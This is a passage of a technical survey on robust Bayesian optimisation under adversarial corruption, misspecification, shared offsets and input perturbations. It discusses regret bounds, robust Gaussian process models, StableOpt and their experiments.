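In two kernel papers from May 2026, an adversary can replace the objective in every round with another function from the RKHS. Iwazaki (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Adversarial Kernelized Bandits*, obtains a regret of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ up to logarithms, the same rate as for a fixed objective. The algorithm is a kernel version of Exp3, which favours inputs with high estimated rewards. A faster variant keeps this rate and reduces the computation per round from order $|\mathcal X|^3$ to $|\mathcal X|\gamma_T^2+\gamma_T^3$. For 10,000 inputs and $\gamma_T=25$, this cuts a trillion operations to about six million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhang, Scarlett and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret in Adversarial Kernel Bandits*, reach the rate $T^{(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)}$ for the Matérn kernel with a related method.

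Neither result is about a corruption budget, but they have a consequence for one. Suppose the corruption in each round is itself a function with bounded RKHS norm, and the adversary fixes it before the draw. The corrupted values $f(x)+c_t(x)$ are then just a changing objective of the kind these algorithms can handle. Regret on true and on corrupted values differs by at most $2C$, so the regret on the true values would be of order

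$$\sqrt{T\gamma_T}+C,$$

without any knowledge of $C$. This does not contradict the lower bounds, because the algorithms randomize and the adversary cannot react to the draw. The smoothness condition is restrictive, though. An adversary who falsifies the readings at a single input and leaves its neighbours alone would violate it.

*Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (2025) defines the corruption budget as the number of evaluations the adversary may corrupt rather than the total size of the corruptions, so each corruption can be arbitrarily large.

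## Other ways to limit corruption

Suppose a temperature sensor short-circuits once and reports 200 units above average when the true value is 2 units above. This reading uses 198 of the corruption budget $C$. In the earlier example with 10,000 rounds and $\gamma_T=25$, the bound for repeated evaluations exceeds the number of rounds once $C$ passes 80, so this one faulty reading makes the guarantee worthless.

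A budget on the total size of the corruption suits an adversary who makes many small changes. Other limits suit other kinds of error, and the choice of limit largely determines what one can prove.

### Limiting the number of corruptions

Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions*, let the adversary see each chosen input and corrupt at most $N$ readings by any amount, even an infinite one. An optimizer that relies on the ordinary posterior mean has no defence against this. If all earlier readings are uncorrupted and the adversary adds $c$ to the newest one, taken at $x_c$, the mean at another input $x$ shifts by

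$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,x_c)}{\sigma^2(x_c)+\lambda}\;c,$$

where the covariance and variance are those of the model just before that reading. The fraction does not depend on any reported value. However small it is, the adversary can pick a $c$ large enough to make a bad input look best. Later readings correct the mistake, but averaging out one that is a million too high takes about a million true ones.

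The remedy is a different statistical model, the robust conjugate Gaussian process, which comes from *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) by Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch. It gives suspicious readings less weight and still has a closed formula for the posterior:

$$\mu^R(x)=\mathbf k(x)^\top(\mathbf K+\lambda\mathbf J)^{-1}(\mathbf y-\mathbf m),\qquad \sigma^R(x)^2=k(x,x)-\mathbf k(x)^\top(\mathbf K+\lambda\mathbf J)^{-1}\mathbf k(x).$$

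The diagonal matrix $\mathbf J$ multiplies the noise variance the model assumes for each reading, and $\mathbf m$ is a small correction. Setting $\mathbf J=\mathbf I$ and $\mathbf m=0$ gives the ordinary GP.

Ezzerg and colleagues choose weights with a plateau, so a reading within distance $L$ of a centre $g(x)$ counts in full. A reading a distance $e$ beyond the plateau has the entry $1+e^2/\tau^2$ in $\mathbf J$, where $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight falls. The model therefore gives a reading $10\tau$ beyond the plateau about a hundred times the usual noise variance. The correction is $-2\lambda e/(\tau^2+e^2)$ for readings above the centre and has the opposite sign for those below.

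The table shows how a single reading affects the posterior at the same sensor, with $\lambda=0.25$, $L=2$, $\tau=1$ and the centre at zero.

| Reading | Ordinary mean | Robust mean | Ordinary variance | Robust variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.17 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.47 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 160 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

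Unlike the ordinary variance, the robust variance depends on the reported value, so an absurd reading leaves the model about as uncertain as before.

### How many corruptions the robust model tolerates

The simpler of the two algorithms, FC-RCGP-UCB, keeps the centre at zero. It makes the plateau wide enough to hold every uncorrupted reading with high probability, so $L$ is the norm bound $B$ plus a bound on the noise. If no readings are corrupted, they all count in full and the model is exactly the ordinary GP.

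A wide plateau also shelters the adversary. With $B=2$ and noise of at most 0.5, $L$ is 2.5, and a report of $-2.5$ at an input worth 2 still counts in full. What the weights achieve is a cap on the damage per corruption. Let $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ be the mean and standard deviation that an ordinary GP would compute from the uncorrupted readings alone. If every honest reading is on the plateau, then

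$$|\mu^R(x)-\mu_u(x)|\le \frac{A\sqrt N}{\sqrt\lambda}\,\sigma_u(x),\qquad A=\sqrt{L^2+\tau^2}+\max_{x'}|\mu_u(x')|+\frac{4\lambda}{3\sqrt3\,\tau}.$$

This resembles the posterior-shift lemma for the ordinary GP, because $N$ corruptions of size $A$ have Euclidean norm $A\sqrt N$. The robust model thus turns a limit on the number of corruptions into a limit on their effective size. The first term of $A$ comes from a reading just outside the plateau, at $e=\tau^2/L$. An infinite outlier would contribute only $\tau$ to that term, so it is a less effective attack than a corrupted reading that looks plausible.

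The optimizer cannot compute $\sigma_u$, since it does not know which readings are uncorrupted. Corrupted readings on the plateau shrink $\sigma^R$ as if they were genuine. To be safe, the proof multiplies $\sigma^R$ by

$$\Psi(N)=\sqrt{1+\frac N\lambda+\left(\frac N\lambda\right)^2},$$

which is about 40 for $N=10$ and $\lambda=0.25$. The resulting regret is at most of order

$$\Psi(N)\,(1+\sqrt N)\,\beta_T\sqrt{T(\gamma_T+N)}$$

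up to logarithmic factors, where $\beta_T$ is the multiplier in the ordinary confidence bounds. For the squared exponential kernel this is about $N^2\sqrt T$, which is sublinear as long as $N$ grows more slowly than $T^{1/4}$.

A centre fixed at zero is crude, because the plateau has to span the whole range of $f$. The second algorithm, A2-RCGP-UCB, moves the centre toward the function as it learns. With a single model, an adversary could shift the centre until uncorrupted readings fell outside the plateau. The algorithm therefore runs an anchor model with the centre at zero and uses the anchor's posterior mean as the centre of a second model, which picks the inputs. In the proof, the second model's plateau has to allow for the anchor's error, so it is wider than the plateau centred at zero, and the regret bound is weaker.

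For regret to be sublinear, $N$ must grow more slowly than the rate in the next table. The rates leave out constants and logarithms, and the brackets give their values at a million rounds. The Matérn column is for $d=2$, $\nu=2.5$ and an objective with bounded norm.

| | Squared exponential | Squared exponential, if $\sigma_u$ were known | Matérn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed centre | $T^{1/4}$ (32) | $T^{1/2}$ (1,000) | $T^{1/7}$ (7) |
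| Adaptive centre | $T^{1/7}$ (7) | $T^{1/3}$ (100) | $T^{1/14}$ (3) |

Ezzerg and colleagues suspect that the factor $\Psi$ comes from the proof technique. They also prove that both algorithms match GP-UCB's regret bound when $N=0$, and call this zero-cost robustness. But $N$ is an input to the algorithms, so the theorem applies to an optimizer set to allow for no corruption. An optimizer set to allow for ten corruptions still uses the wider intervals even if none occur.

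### Experiments with large outliers

In the experiments, the adversary could corrupt about $T^{1/3}$ readings, more than the proofs cover, and it corrupted them as early as possible. On the Forrester function, a one-dimensional test problem, it reported low values near the maximum and high values far from it, and could do this about five times in 100 rounds. GP-UCB had the highest regret, while the adaptive version kept its regret low. Without corruption, both robust versions performed almost identically to GP-UCB.

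Another task was to tune the learning rate and weight decay of an image classifier while simulated crashes returned an accuracy of $-2$. Unlike the robust versions, GP-UCB tended to avoid good settings after a crash. The hardest task was to tune 36 parameters that controlled a simulated lunar lander, with false reward readings of $-1{,}000$. No method had converged after 300 evaluations, but the robust versions had lower regret than GP-UCB.

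As in the experiments on the corruption budget, the tested algorithms were less conservative than those in the theorems. They estimated $N$ by counting the readings outside the plateau, though setting $N$ to zero in the confidence bounds also worked well. One suggested setting for $L$ is the 95% quantile of the readings' distances from their median, which puts about one reading in twenty outside the plateau even if none are corrupted.

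In their experiments, Ezzerg and colleagues also used $\sigma^R$ in place of $\sigma_u$, without the factor $\Psi$. They justify this by claiming that $\sigma^R$ is at least as large as the standard deviation computed from a subset of the data. Their regret proof correctly uses the opposite inequality, since extra readings can only lower the variance. The intervals in the experiments may therefore have been too narrow, although this did no visible harm.

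### Outlier-robust models without such guarantees

A simpler way to deal with outliers is to discard suspicious readings, as in a method that Martinez-Cantin and colleagues proposed in 2018 and Ezzerg and colleagues call DiagnosticsGP. One version fits a GP with a heavy-tailed noise model, drops the readings that are very unlikely under it, and fits an ordinary GP to the rest. This corresponds to the limit $\tau\to0$ of the plateau weights, where the weight falls to zero at the edge of the plateau.

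DiagnosticsGP did well on the Forrester function, and in some runs with extremely large corruptions it beat the adaptive robust version. But discarding a genuine reading does more harm than giving it less weight. On the lunar lander, DiagnosticsGP did worse than plain GP-UCB, and Ezzerg and colleagues suspect that it rejected many genuine readings. A Student-t process, which models the function itself as heavy-tailed, also did worse than GP-UCB there. Neither method has a known regret bound.

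Suwandi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization with q-Exponential Surrogates*, propose a model between the Gaussian and the Student-t. It computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with the ordinary GP formulas but assumes heavier tails:

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mu(x)|>a\,\sigma(x)\big)\le e^{-a^q/2}.$$

The case $q=2$ is Gaussian, and a smaller $q$ means heavier tails and wider confidence bounds. With 100 inputs and a failure probability of 0.01, the multiplier on $\sigma$ in round 100 is 6.2 for $q=2$, 11.3 for $q=1.5$ and 38 for $q=1$.

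This model has a sublinear regret bound, of order $(\log T)^{1/q}\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, but the proof assumes that the stated tail probabilities are valid and that the noise is Gaussian, so it doesn't cover corrupted readings. For a given kernel, a reading of 200 still moves the posterior mean to 160, whatever the value of $q$. Much of the protection comes from the wider intervals, as in widened GP-UCB. By the posterior-shift lemma, the increase from 6.2 to 11.3 covers a corruption budget $C$ of about 2.6 when $\lambda=0.25$. The model can also gain some robustness when it refits the kernel, because its fitting criterion gives isolated spikes less influence.

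Suwandi and colleagues tested the model on two signal-processing tasks, tuning an antenna array and an adaptive filter, with 100 evaluations and ten runs each. The table gives the best true values, in decibels, found when the data were corrupted.

| | Antenna array | Adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|
| GP-UCB | 6.96 | 13.9 |
| GP-UCB with truncated readings | 7.28 | 14.7 |
| $q$-exponential UCB, $q=1.5$ | 8.02 | 15.9 |
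| $q$-exponential UCB, $q=0.5$ | 7.01 | 13.8 |

With $q=1.5$, the gains over the strongest baseline were statistically significant, and the method lost no performance on clean data. With $q=0.5$, it explored too much. The comparison did not include the robust conjugate GP or any algorithm with a corruption budget. The scores also overstate performance in practice because they use the true value of the best input tried. The algorithm returns the input with the highest reading, and a single upward outlier can determine which input that is.

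### Offsets that do not depend on the input

Every successful attack so far treats inputs differently. The adversary lowers the readings at the best input and leaves its rivals alone. Kirschner and Krause (2021), in *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits*, take this power away. The reading in round $t$ is

$$y_t=f(x_t)+b_t+z_t,$$

where the offset $b_t$ may depend on all earlier inputs and readings but not on the current choice $x_t$. One of their examples is a gas detector for free-electron lasers, whose amplification operators have to readjust as the signal grows. Each readjustment shifts all subsequent readings together. A match under one temperature sensor would violate the assumption.

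No algorithm can learn the absolute level of $f$ from such readings, since raising $f$ everywhere by 1 gives the same readings as raising every offset by 1. Finding where $f$ is largest only requires the differences in $f$ between inputs, and a shared offset cancels out of those differences.

Kirschner and Krause give two ways to estimate a difference $f(x)-f(x')$. The two-point scheme evaluates both inputs in random order and subtracts one reading from the other. The one-point scheme needs only one evaluation. It tosses a coin to choose between $x$ and $x'$, then reports twice the reading if it chose $x$ and minus twice the reading if it chose $x'$. The expected result is

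$$\tfrac12\cdot2\big(f(x)+b_t\big)-\tfrac12\cdot2\big(f(x')+b_t\big)=f(x)-f(x').$$

The two inputs in the earlier example have values 1.0 and 0.8. With an offset of 5 and no noise, the one-point scheme returns 12 or $-11.6$, which average to the correct difference of 0.2. The typical error of the average falls to 0.2 after about 3,500 tosses. The two-point scheme gets 0.2 from a single pair of evaluations. If the offset drops from 5 to 4 between the two evaluations, the scheme returns 1.2 or $-0.8$ depending on the order, and these also average to 0.2.

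The randomness is essential. GP-UCB is deterministic, so an adversary could predict when it will evaluate the better input and subtract 0.3 only then. The offset would formally depend only on the past but do as much damage as one that depends on the current input. Tossing a coin after the adversary has chosen the offset prevents this.

A dueling bandit algorithm works with estimated differences between pairs of inputs. Human preference labels give only the winner of each pair, whereas the feedback here also includes the size of the difference. Kirschner and Krause compare the input that currently looks best with a challenger, which they choose to minimize the ratio of squared expected regret to information gained. In some rounds the algorithm uses only the input that currently looks best and gains no information. Earlier versions of this approach needed on the order of $|\mathcal X|^4$ operations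 per round for a domain of $|\mathcal X|$ inputs, while theirs needs on the order of $|\mathcal X|$.

If every offset is at most $b_{\max}$ in size, the regret with the one-point scheme is of order

$$(b_{\max}+s)\,\gamma_T\sqrt T$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $s$ is the noise level. For the two-point scheme, $b_{\max}$ gives way to $D$, the largest difference between the two offsets in a pair. The adversary must then fix both offsets before the algorithm chooses the pair. The optimizer has to know $b_{\max}$ or $D$ in either case.

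Regret is still sublinear for smooth kernels even when the total corruption reaches $b_{\max}T$. This doesn't contradict the result that regret of order $C$ is unavoidable, because the proof relies on an adversary who can make a good option look bad. Bogunovic, Li and colleagues cite the contrast as evidence that assumptions about the adversary's power can drastically change the problem.

The kernel versions of Exp3 from 2026, which handle a changing objective, should also handle shared offsets, because adding the same $b_t$ to $f(x)$ at every input $x$ leaves the regret unchanged. The kernel would need an added constant so that $f+b_t$ satisfies a norm bound. The rate would then be $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ instead of $\gamma_T\sqrt T$.

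In experiments with linear functions, Kirschner and Krause found that an ordinary upper-confidence-bound algorithm did best when there were no offsets but much worse when there were. When the offset drifted down by 0.1 per round without limit, only the two-point scheme kept its regret sublinear. Consecutive offsets differed by only 0.1, however large the total drift became.

The results for a nonlinear function on a $30\times30$ grid were less one-sided. The offsets imitated a device that recalibrates itself whenever the average of its last ten readings leaves a set range. GP-UCB did as well as the two-point scheme and better than the one-point scheme. Kirschner and Krause conclude that GP-UCB is inherently robust up to a point. They also tried larger confidence multipliers, as widened GP-UCB would use, and saw no improvement. With an unbounded drift, GP-UCB and the one-point scheme had regret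 proportional to $T$, but the two-point scheme was unaffected.

### A small error at every input

Some errors come from a wrong model and not from an adversary. The kernel may be too smooth for the objective, or someone may have estimated its parameters badly. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that some function $\tilde f$ with norm at most $B$ comes within $\zeta$ of the true objective at every input. The readings are then

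$$y_t=\tilde f(x_t)+m(x_t)+z_t,\qquad |m(x)|\le\zeta,$$

with a fixed, unknown error function $m$. Repeating an evaluation doesn't help, since the error at a given input is the same each time.

For the most flexible kernels, every continuous function fits this description for any $\zeta>0$ if $B$ is large enough. The user can therefore reduce the model error $\zeta$ by increasing the norm bound $B$, but a larger $B$ widens the ordinary confidence intervals.

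Bogunovic and Krause point out that one can also view the error as fixed corruption whose budget grows with $T$. The total can be as high as $\zeta T$, but knowing that no single error exceeds $\zeta$ helps a great deal. In the posterior-shift lemma, the Euclidean norm of $t$ errors of size $\zeta$ is $\zeta\sqrt t$, whereas a budget of $C=\zeta t$ would have to allow for $\zeta t$. Their algorithm EC-GP-UCB (the EC is for "enlarged confidence") therefore evaluates

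$$x_t=\arg\max_x\;\mu_{t-1}(x)+\left(\beta_t+\frac{\zeta\sqrt t}{\sqrt\lambda}\right)\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

The usual proof then gives the ordinary regret bound plus a term of order

$$\zeta\sqrt T\cdot\sqrt{T\gamma_T}=\zeta T\sqrt{\gamma_T}.$$

With $T=10{,}000$, $\gamma_T=25$ and $\zeta=0.01$, the extra term is 500, ignoring constants. With only a bound of $\zeta T=100$ on the total corruption, the corresponding terms would be 50,000 for widened GP-UCB and 12,500 for repeated evaluations, both more than the number of rounds. The argument for EC-GP-UCB uses only the limit on corruption in each round, so it also covers an adversary who sees the chosen input before corrupting its evaluation by at most $\zeta$.

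But the extra regret is proportional to $T$, so in the example the bound on average loss per round never falls below the order of $\zeta\sqrt{\gamma_T}=0.05$, however long the search runs. Bogunovic and Krause show that regret of order $\zeta T$ is unavoidable in general. Suppose $\tilde f$ is zero everywhere and the true objective is zero except at one input, where it is $\zeta$. On a continuous domain, evaluations elsewhere provide no information about the location of that input, so a search almost certainly misses it and loses $\zeta$ in every round. For linear functions with $d$ coordinates and many options, earlier work shows that an extra factor of $\sqrt d$ is also unavoidable, which matches $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ up to logarithms.

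A second algorithm, Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling, does not require $\zeta$ to be known. In each phase, it evaluates the inputs with the highest uncertainty and eliminates poor ones. It achieves the same rates up to logarithmic factors, and its regret returns to the standard rate when the model is exact.

### The limits compared

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The first row is Robust GP Phased Elimination, and the second is the fixed-centre robust GP with the squared exponential kernel. "Tolerated" means the regret bound stays sublinear, for kernels whose information gain grows slowly enough.

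| What is limited | What the adversary sees before corrupting | Total corruption tolerated | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed size, at most $C$ | The chosen input | $C$ below order $T/\gamma_T^{3/2}$ | $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}+C\gamma_T^{3/2}$ |
| Number of corrupted readings, at most $N$ | The chosen input | Any size, with $N$ below order $T^{1/4}$ | $(1+N^2)\sqrt T$ |
| Size of a shared offset, at most $b_{\max}$ per round | All earlier rounds, not the current choice | $b_{\max}T$ | $(b_{\max}+s)\gamma_T\sqrt T$ |
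| Difference between the two offsets in a pair, at most $D$ | Everything before the current pair | Any size | $(D+s)\gamma_T\sqrt T$ |
| Error at each input, at most $\zeta$ | Nothing, because the error is fixed | None for constant $\zeta$: regret grows in proportion to $T$ | Ordinary bound $+\;\zeta T\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ |

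## Finding an input that stays good when it is perturbed

Even when its evaluations are uncorrupted, an optimizer can report an input that performs poorly in use. An engineer may tune a robot's settings in simulation and then use them on a real robot that behaves differently, or users' tastes may change after a system has learned what to recommend. *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues, 2018) models such mismatches as an adversary who does not interfere with the search but then moves the reported input by up to a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$. The goal is to find an input whose value stays high wherever the adversary moves it.

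### Narrow peaks and broad peaks

Let $d(x,x')$ be a distance between inputs, and let $N_\varepsilon(x)$ be the set of inputs $x'$ with $d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$. The worst-case value of $x$ is

$$g(x)=\min_{x'\in N_\varepsilon(x)}f(x').$$

A stable optimum $x^*_\varepsilon$ is an input with the highest worst-case value, so it solves the max-min problem $\max_x\min_{x'\in N_\varepsilon(x)}f(x')$. The $\varepsilon$-regret of a reported input is its shortfall from that value:

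$$r_\varepsilon(x)=g(x^*_\varepsilon)-g(x).$$

Suppose a function on a line has two peaks. The narrow peak has height 1.0 and falls by 0.1 for every 0.01 of distance from its top. The broad peak has height 0.8 and falls by 0.02 over the same distance.

| Perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ | Worst-case value, narrow peak | Worst-case value, broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
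| 0.025 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

With $\varepsilon=0.06$, the stable optimum is the top of the broad peak, and the top of the narrow peak has an $\varepsilon$-regret of 0.28. GP-UCB moves toward the narrow peak because it is higher. More evaluations do not help because they only locate that peak more precisely.

### StableOpt

The algorithm of Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues, StableOpt, uses the ordinary confidence bounds. Write $U_{t-1}(x)$ for the upper bound $\mu_{t-1}(x)+\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ and $L_{t-1}(x)$ for the lower bound. Each round has two steps:

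1. Choose the centre $\tilde x_t$ whose neighbourhood looks best under optimistic assumptions: $\tilde x_t=\arg\max_x\min_{x'\in N_\varepsilon(x)}U_{t-1}(x')$.
2. Evaluate the input in that neighbourhood with the lowest lower bound: $x_t=\arg\min_{x'\in N_\varepsilon(\tilde x_t)}L_{t-1}(x')$.

The algorithm first applies GP-UCB's optimism to worst-case values. It then pessimistically estimates where the adversary would move the centre, and evaluates the function at that point instead of at the centre.

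At the end, StableOpt returns the $\tilde x_t$ with the largest $L_{t-1}(x_t)$, the centre whose neighbourhood had the highest guaranteed value when the algorithm chose it.

The first step is itself a hard optimization problem. On a grid, a computer can check every centre and all its neighbours. For continuous domains, Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues suggest an approximate local search.

### Why the guarantee holds

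The proof resembles the one for GP-UCB. Assume that the confidence bounds contain $f$ everywhere. Then

$$g(x^*_\varepsilon)\le\min_{x'\in N_\varepsilon(x^*_\varepsilon)}U_{t-1}(x')\le\min_{x'\in N_\varepsilon(\tilde x_t)}U_{t-1}(x')\le U_{t-1}(x_t).$$

The first inequality holds because $U_{t-1}$ is never below $f$, the second because $\tilde x_t$ has the best optimistic neighbourhood, and the third because $x_t$ lies in that neighbourhood. In the other direction,

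$$g(\tilde x_t)\ge\min_{x'\in N_\varepsilon(\tilde x_t)}L_{t-1}(x')=L_{t-1}(x_t),$$

because $x_t$ is the neighbour with the lowest lower bound. Subtracting gives

$$r_\varepsilon(\tilde x_t)\le U_{t-1}(x_t)-L_{t-1}(x_t)=2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t).$$

The $\varepsilon$-regret of the centre is therefore at most the width of the interval at the evaluated input, and the evaluation shrinks that interval.

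The same argument limits $g(x^*_\varepsilon)-L_{t-1}(x_t)$, which is at least as large as the regret. The reported centre has the smallest such difference of all rounds, so its regret is at most the average width. Using the limit on the sum of variances from the GP-UCB proof,

$$r_\varepsilon(x^{(T)})\le\frac{2\beta_T}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)\le\beta_T\sqrt{\frac{C_1\gamma_T}{T}},\qquad C_1=\frac{8}{\ln(1+1/\lambda)}.$$

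To bring the $\varepsilon$-regret below a target $\Delta$, it is therefore enough that

$$\frac{T}{\beta_T^2\gamma_T}\ge\frac{C_1}{\Delta^2}.$$

Neither the radius nor the distance appears in this condition. When $\varepsilon=0$ and the distance is an ordinary one, StableOpt becomes GP-UCB and the condition is the usual one for simple regret.

A small example shows why it is essential to evaluate the neighbour with the lowest lower bound. Suppose there are four unrelated inputs in two groups, and the adversary can move a reported input anywhere within its group. The two inputs in group A are worth 1 and 0, and both inputs in group B are worth 0.5. Group B is the right answer because its worst-case value is 0.5, while group A's is 0. Let $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=2$, and leave out noise.

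A natural alternative, which Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues call MaxiMin-GP-UCB, chooses the group in the same way but then evaluates the input with the lowest *upper* bound. Suppose it starts with the good input in group A. That input's upper bound drops from 2 to 1.91 and then falls slowly toward 1. The bad input's upper bound stays at 2, so the rule never evaluates it. The rule evaluates inputs in group B at most 13 times and then reports group A forever.

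StableOpt evaluates the bad input next, because its lower bound of $-2$ is the lowest in the group. It stops selecting group A after at most 17 evaluations.

### How many evaluations the theorem asks for

For ten unrelated inputs with $\lambda=0.25$, noise of standard deviation 0.5, a norm bound of $B=2$ and a failure probability of 0.01, $\gamma_T$ is about 18.6 and the theoretical $\beta_T$ is about 8.8 after 100 evaluations. The theorem then limits the $\varepsilon$-regret to 8.5, which rules nothing out because two values of such a function can differ by at most 2.83.

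For $\Delta=0.1$, the condition first holds at about eight million evaluations. Most of that number comes from looseness in the proof, since 11,000 evaluations are enough to get $\varepsilon$-regret of at most 0.1 with 99% probability. One could instead evaluate each of the ten inputs 1,100 times, find the worst average in each input's neighbourhood, and pick the input for which this worst average is best. With 99% probability, every average would be within 0.05 of the true value, so the regret would be at most 0.1.

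All the StableOpt experiments used $\beta=2$ because the theoretical value was too conservative, and the three whose length is known ran for 100 or 120 rounds. Even with $\beta=2$, the condition would require about 106,000 evaluations in the ten-input example. The experiments therefore test a practical version of StableOpt that the theorem does not cover.

### Hidden valleys

The lower bound for corrupted evaluations relies on hiding a narrow peak. This does not work when the adversary can move the reported input, because the adversary can push the report off the peak, which makes all inputs about equally bad.

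Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues instead hide a narrow valley of depth $2\Delta$ in a function that is otherwise close to zero. Every input within $\varepsilon$ of the bottom then has a worst-case value of $-2\Delta$, even if its own value is zero. The optimizer has to locate the valley to report an input far enough away. With noise of standard deviation $s$, detecting the valley takes on the order of $s^2/\Delta^2$ evaluations inside it. If the valley could be in any of $M$ places, the total is of order $Ms^2/\Delta^2$.

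As with hidden peaks, the norm bound limits the number of places. The result is that any algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{s^2}{\Delta^2}\left(\ln\frac B\Delta\right)^{d/2}\ \text{(squared exponential)},\qquad\frac{s^2}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac B\Delta\right)^{d/\nu}\ \text{(Matérn)}$$

evaluations, where $d$ is now the number of coordinates. For the squared exponential kernel, StableOpt's own requirement is of order $\frac1{\Delta^2}(\ln\frac1\Delta)^{2d}$, up to logarithmic factors whose powers do not depend on $d$.

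Cai and Scarlett point out a weakness in this lower bound. On a unit square with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the inputs within reach of the valley make up about 3% of the area, so an algorithm that reports a random input without making any evaluations is right about 97% of the time. The theorem therefore applies only to algorithms that must succeed with probability very close to one, and this probability approaches one as the radius shrinks or the dimension grows.

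Their remedy is a set of functions on which random guessing does badly. In one dimension, the function is zero on a plateau of width $3\varepsilon$ and $-2\Delta$ everywhere else. Only the middle third of the plateau is safe, because the adversary can push any other input off the edge. So the optimizer should report an input from the middle third, unless that third contains a narrow spike down to $-4\Delta$. The adversary can reach the spike from anywhere in the middle third, so the optimizer should then report an input far outside the plateau.

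The optimizer can tell the two cases apart only by evaluating the spike's location, and there are many possible locations. This argument gives the same lower bounds for any required success probability above 2/3, with an extra factor of $\ln(1/\delta)$ for failure probability $\delta$.

In one passage, Cai and Scarlett claim that the result holds even if the algorithm needs to succeed only 1% of the time. Their proof does not support this, since it relies on a lemma that requires a failure probability $\delta<1/3$. An algorithm that chose between the middle of the plateau and a distant input with equal probability would succeed half the time on every function in the set, without evaluating the function at all.

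### Adversaries who change something else

StableOpt's proof does not require $d$ to be a distance in the mathematical sense. Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues use this generality to cover problems that look quite different.

In one of them, the objective $f(x,\theta)$ depends on settings $x$ that the user controls and parameters $\theta$ that the user can choose during the search but not afterward. For example, a robot engineer can simulate any floor friction but has to accept the friction of the real floor. The goal is to find the $x$ that maximizes $\min_\theta f(x,\theta)$. At each step, StableOpt chooses the $x_t$ that maximizes the minimum over $\theta$ of the upper bound on $f$, then the $\theta_t$ that minimizes the lower bound at $x_t$.

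In a related problem, the user has an estimate $\bar\theta$ of the true parameter and wants protection only against values near it. In a third problem, the inputs come in groups and the user wants the group whose worst member is best. The table shows how each problem fits the original definition.

| Problem | Distance | Radius | What the adversary can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown parameters | $\lVert x-x'\rVert$, ignoring $\theta$ | 0 | Change $\theta$ freely, but not $x$ |
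| Estimated parameters | $d_0(\theta,\theta')$ if $x=x'$, infinite otherwise | $\varepsilon$ | Move $\theta$ by up to $\varepsilon$ from the estimate |
| Groups | 0 within a group, 1 between groups | 0 | Swap the reported input for any other in its group |

The theorem also holds when there are parameters, except that $\gamma_T$ then measures the information about $f$ as a function of $x$ and $\theta$ together. With a squared exponential kernel, two settings and three parameters, the relevant dimension is five instead of two, so the theorem requires many more evaluations.

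### Experiments with StableOpt

The main test function, which Bertsimas and colleagues used in earlier work on robust optimization, is a two-variable polynomial with several local maxima. The adversary can move the reported input by up to 0.5. The worst-case values come from Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues, and the unperturbed value of the stable optimum follows from the polynomial's formula.

| Input | Value if nobody moves it | Worst value within 0.5 |
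|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum, at (2.82, 4.0) | 20.82 | −22.34 |
| Stable optimum, at (−0.195, 0.284) | 0.78 | −4.33 |

Reporting the ordinary maximum thus has an $\varepsilon$-regret of about 18. If the adversary never acts, however, the value at the stable optimum is 20 lower than at the ordinary maximum.

StableOpt was compared with GP-UCB, MaxiMin-GP-UCB and two hybrids. The hybrids evaluated either random inputs or the inputs that GP-UCB would choose, but used StableOpt's rule to choose which input to report at the end. Here MaxiMin-GP-UCB evaluated and reported the centre itself. Over 100 rounds, averaged over 100 repetitions, StableOpt had much lower $\varepsilon$-regret than all four. In the later rounds, the other methods reported inputs close to the ordinary maximum. Adding StableOpt's reporting rule to GP-UCB's evaluations, as one hybrid did, was evidently not enough to match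 StableOpt.

For these runs, Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues fitted the kernel to 500 random points with values above −15, five times as many points as the search could evaluate. A real search might not have this extra data, so the absolute results are probably better than one should expect in practice. The comparison between methods is still fair because they all used the same kernel.

A second experiment used 2,024 measurements of chlorophyll in a vertical slice of Lake Zürich. The task was to find a rectangle of fixed size in which the concentration is high throughout, which is useful if high concentrations matter only over a wide area. The hybrid with GP-UCB's evaluations did best in the early rounds, but after 120 rounds only StableOpt returned a near-optimal rectangle.

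In the robot-pushing task, the inputs are the robot's two starting coordinates and the duration of the push, and the objective is 5 minus the object's final distance from a target. The target can be either of two locations, and the push has to work reasonably well for both. This is a case of the unknown-parameter problem in which $\theta$ has only two values. Over 30 random pairs of targets, StableOpt did noticeably better than its competitors except in some of the first rounds.

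The film task is the group version of the problem. Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues sorted the 1,682 films in the MovieLens-100K data set into 80 groups by similarity. For each of 500 test users, the algorithm had to find the group with the highest minimum rating from that user. The ratings came from a model with 15 features per film, which filled in the many ratings missing from the data. GP-UCB, MaxiMin-GP-UCB and StableOpt all improved quickly, but only StableOpt found the best group. This task used the version of MaxiMin-GP-UCB that gets stuck in the example with groups A and B.

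No other algorithm, including the competitors, had a guarantee for this problem at the time. The results show that methods built for the ordinary maximum fail here, but they are weaker evidence of how close StableOpt comes to the best possible search.

### Evaluating in batches

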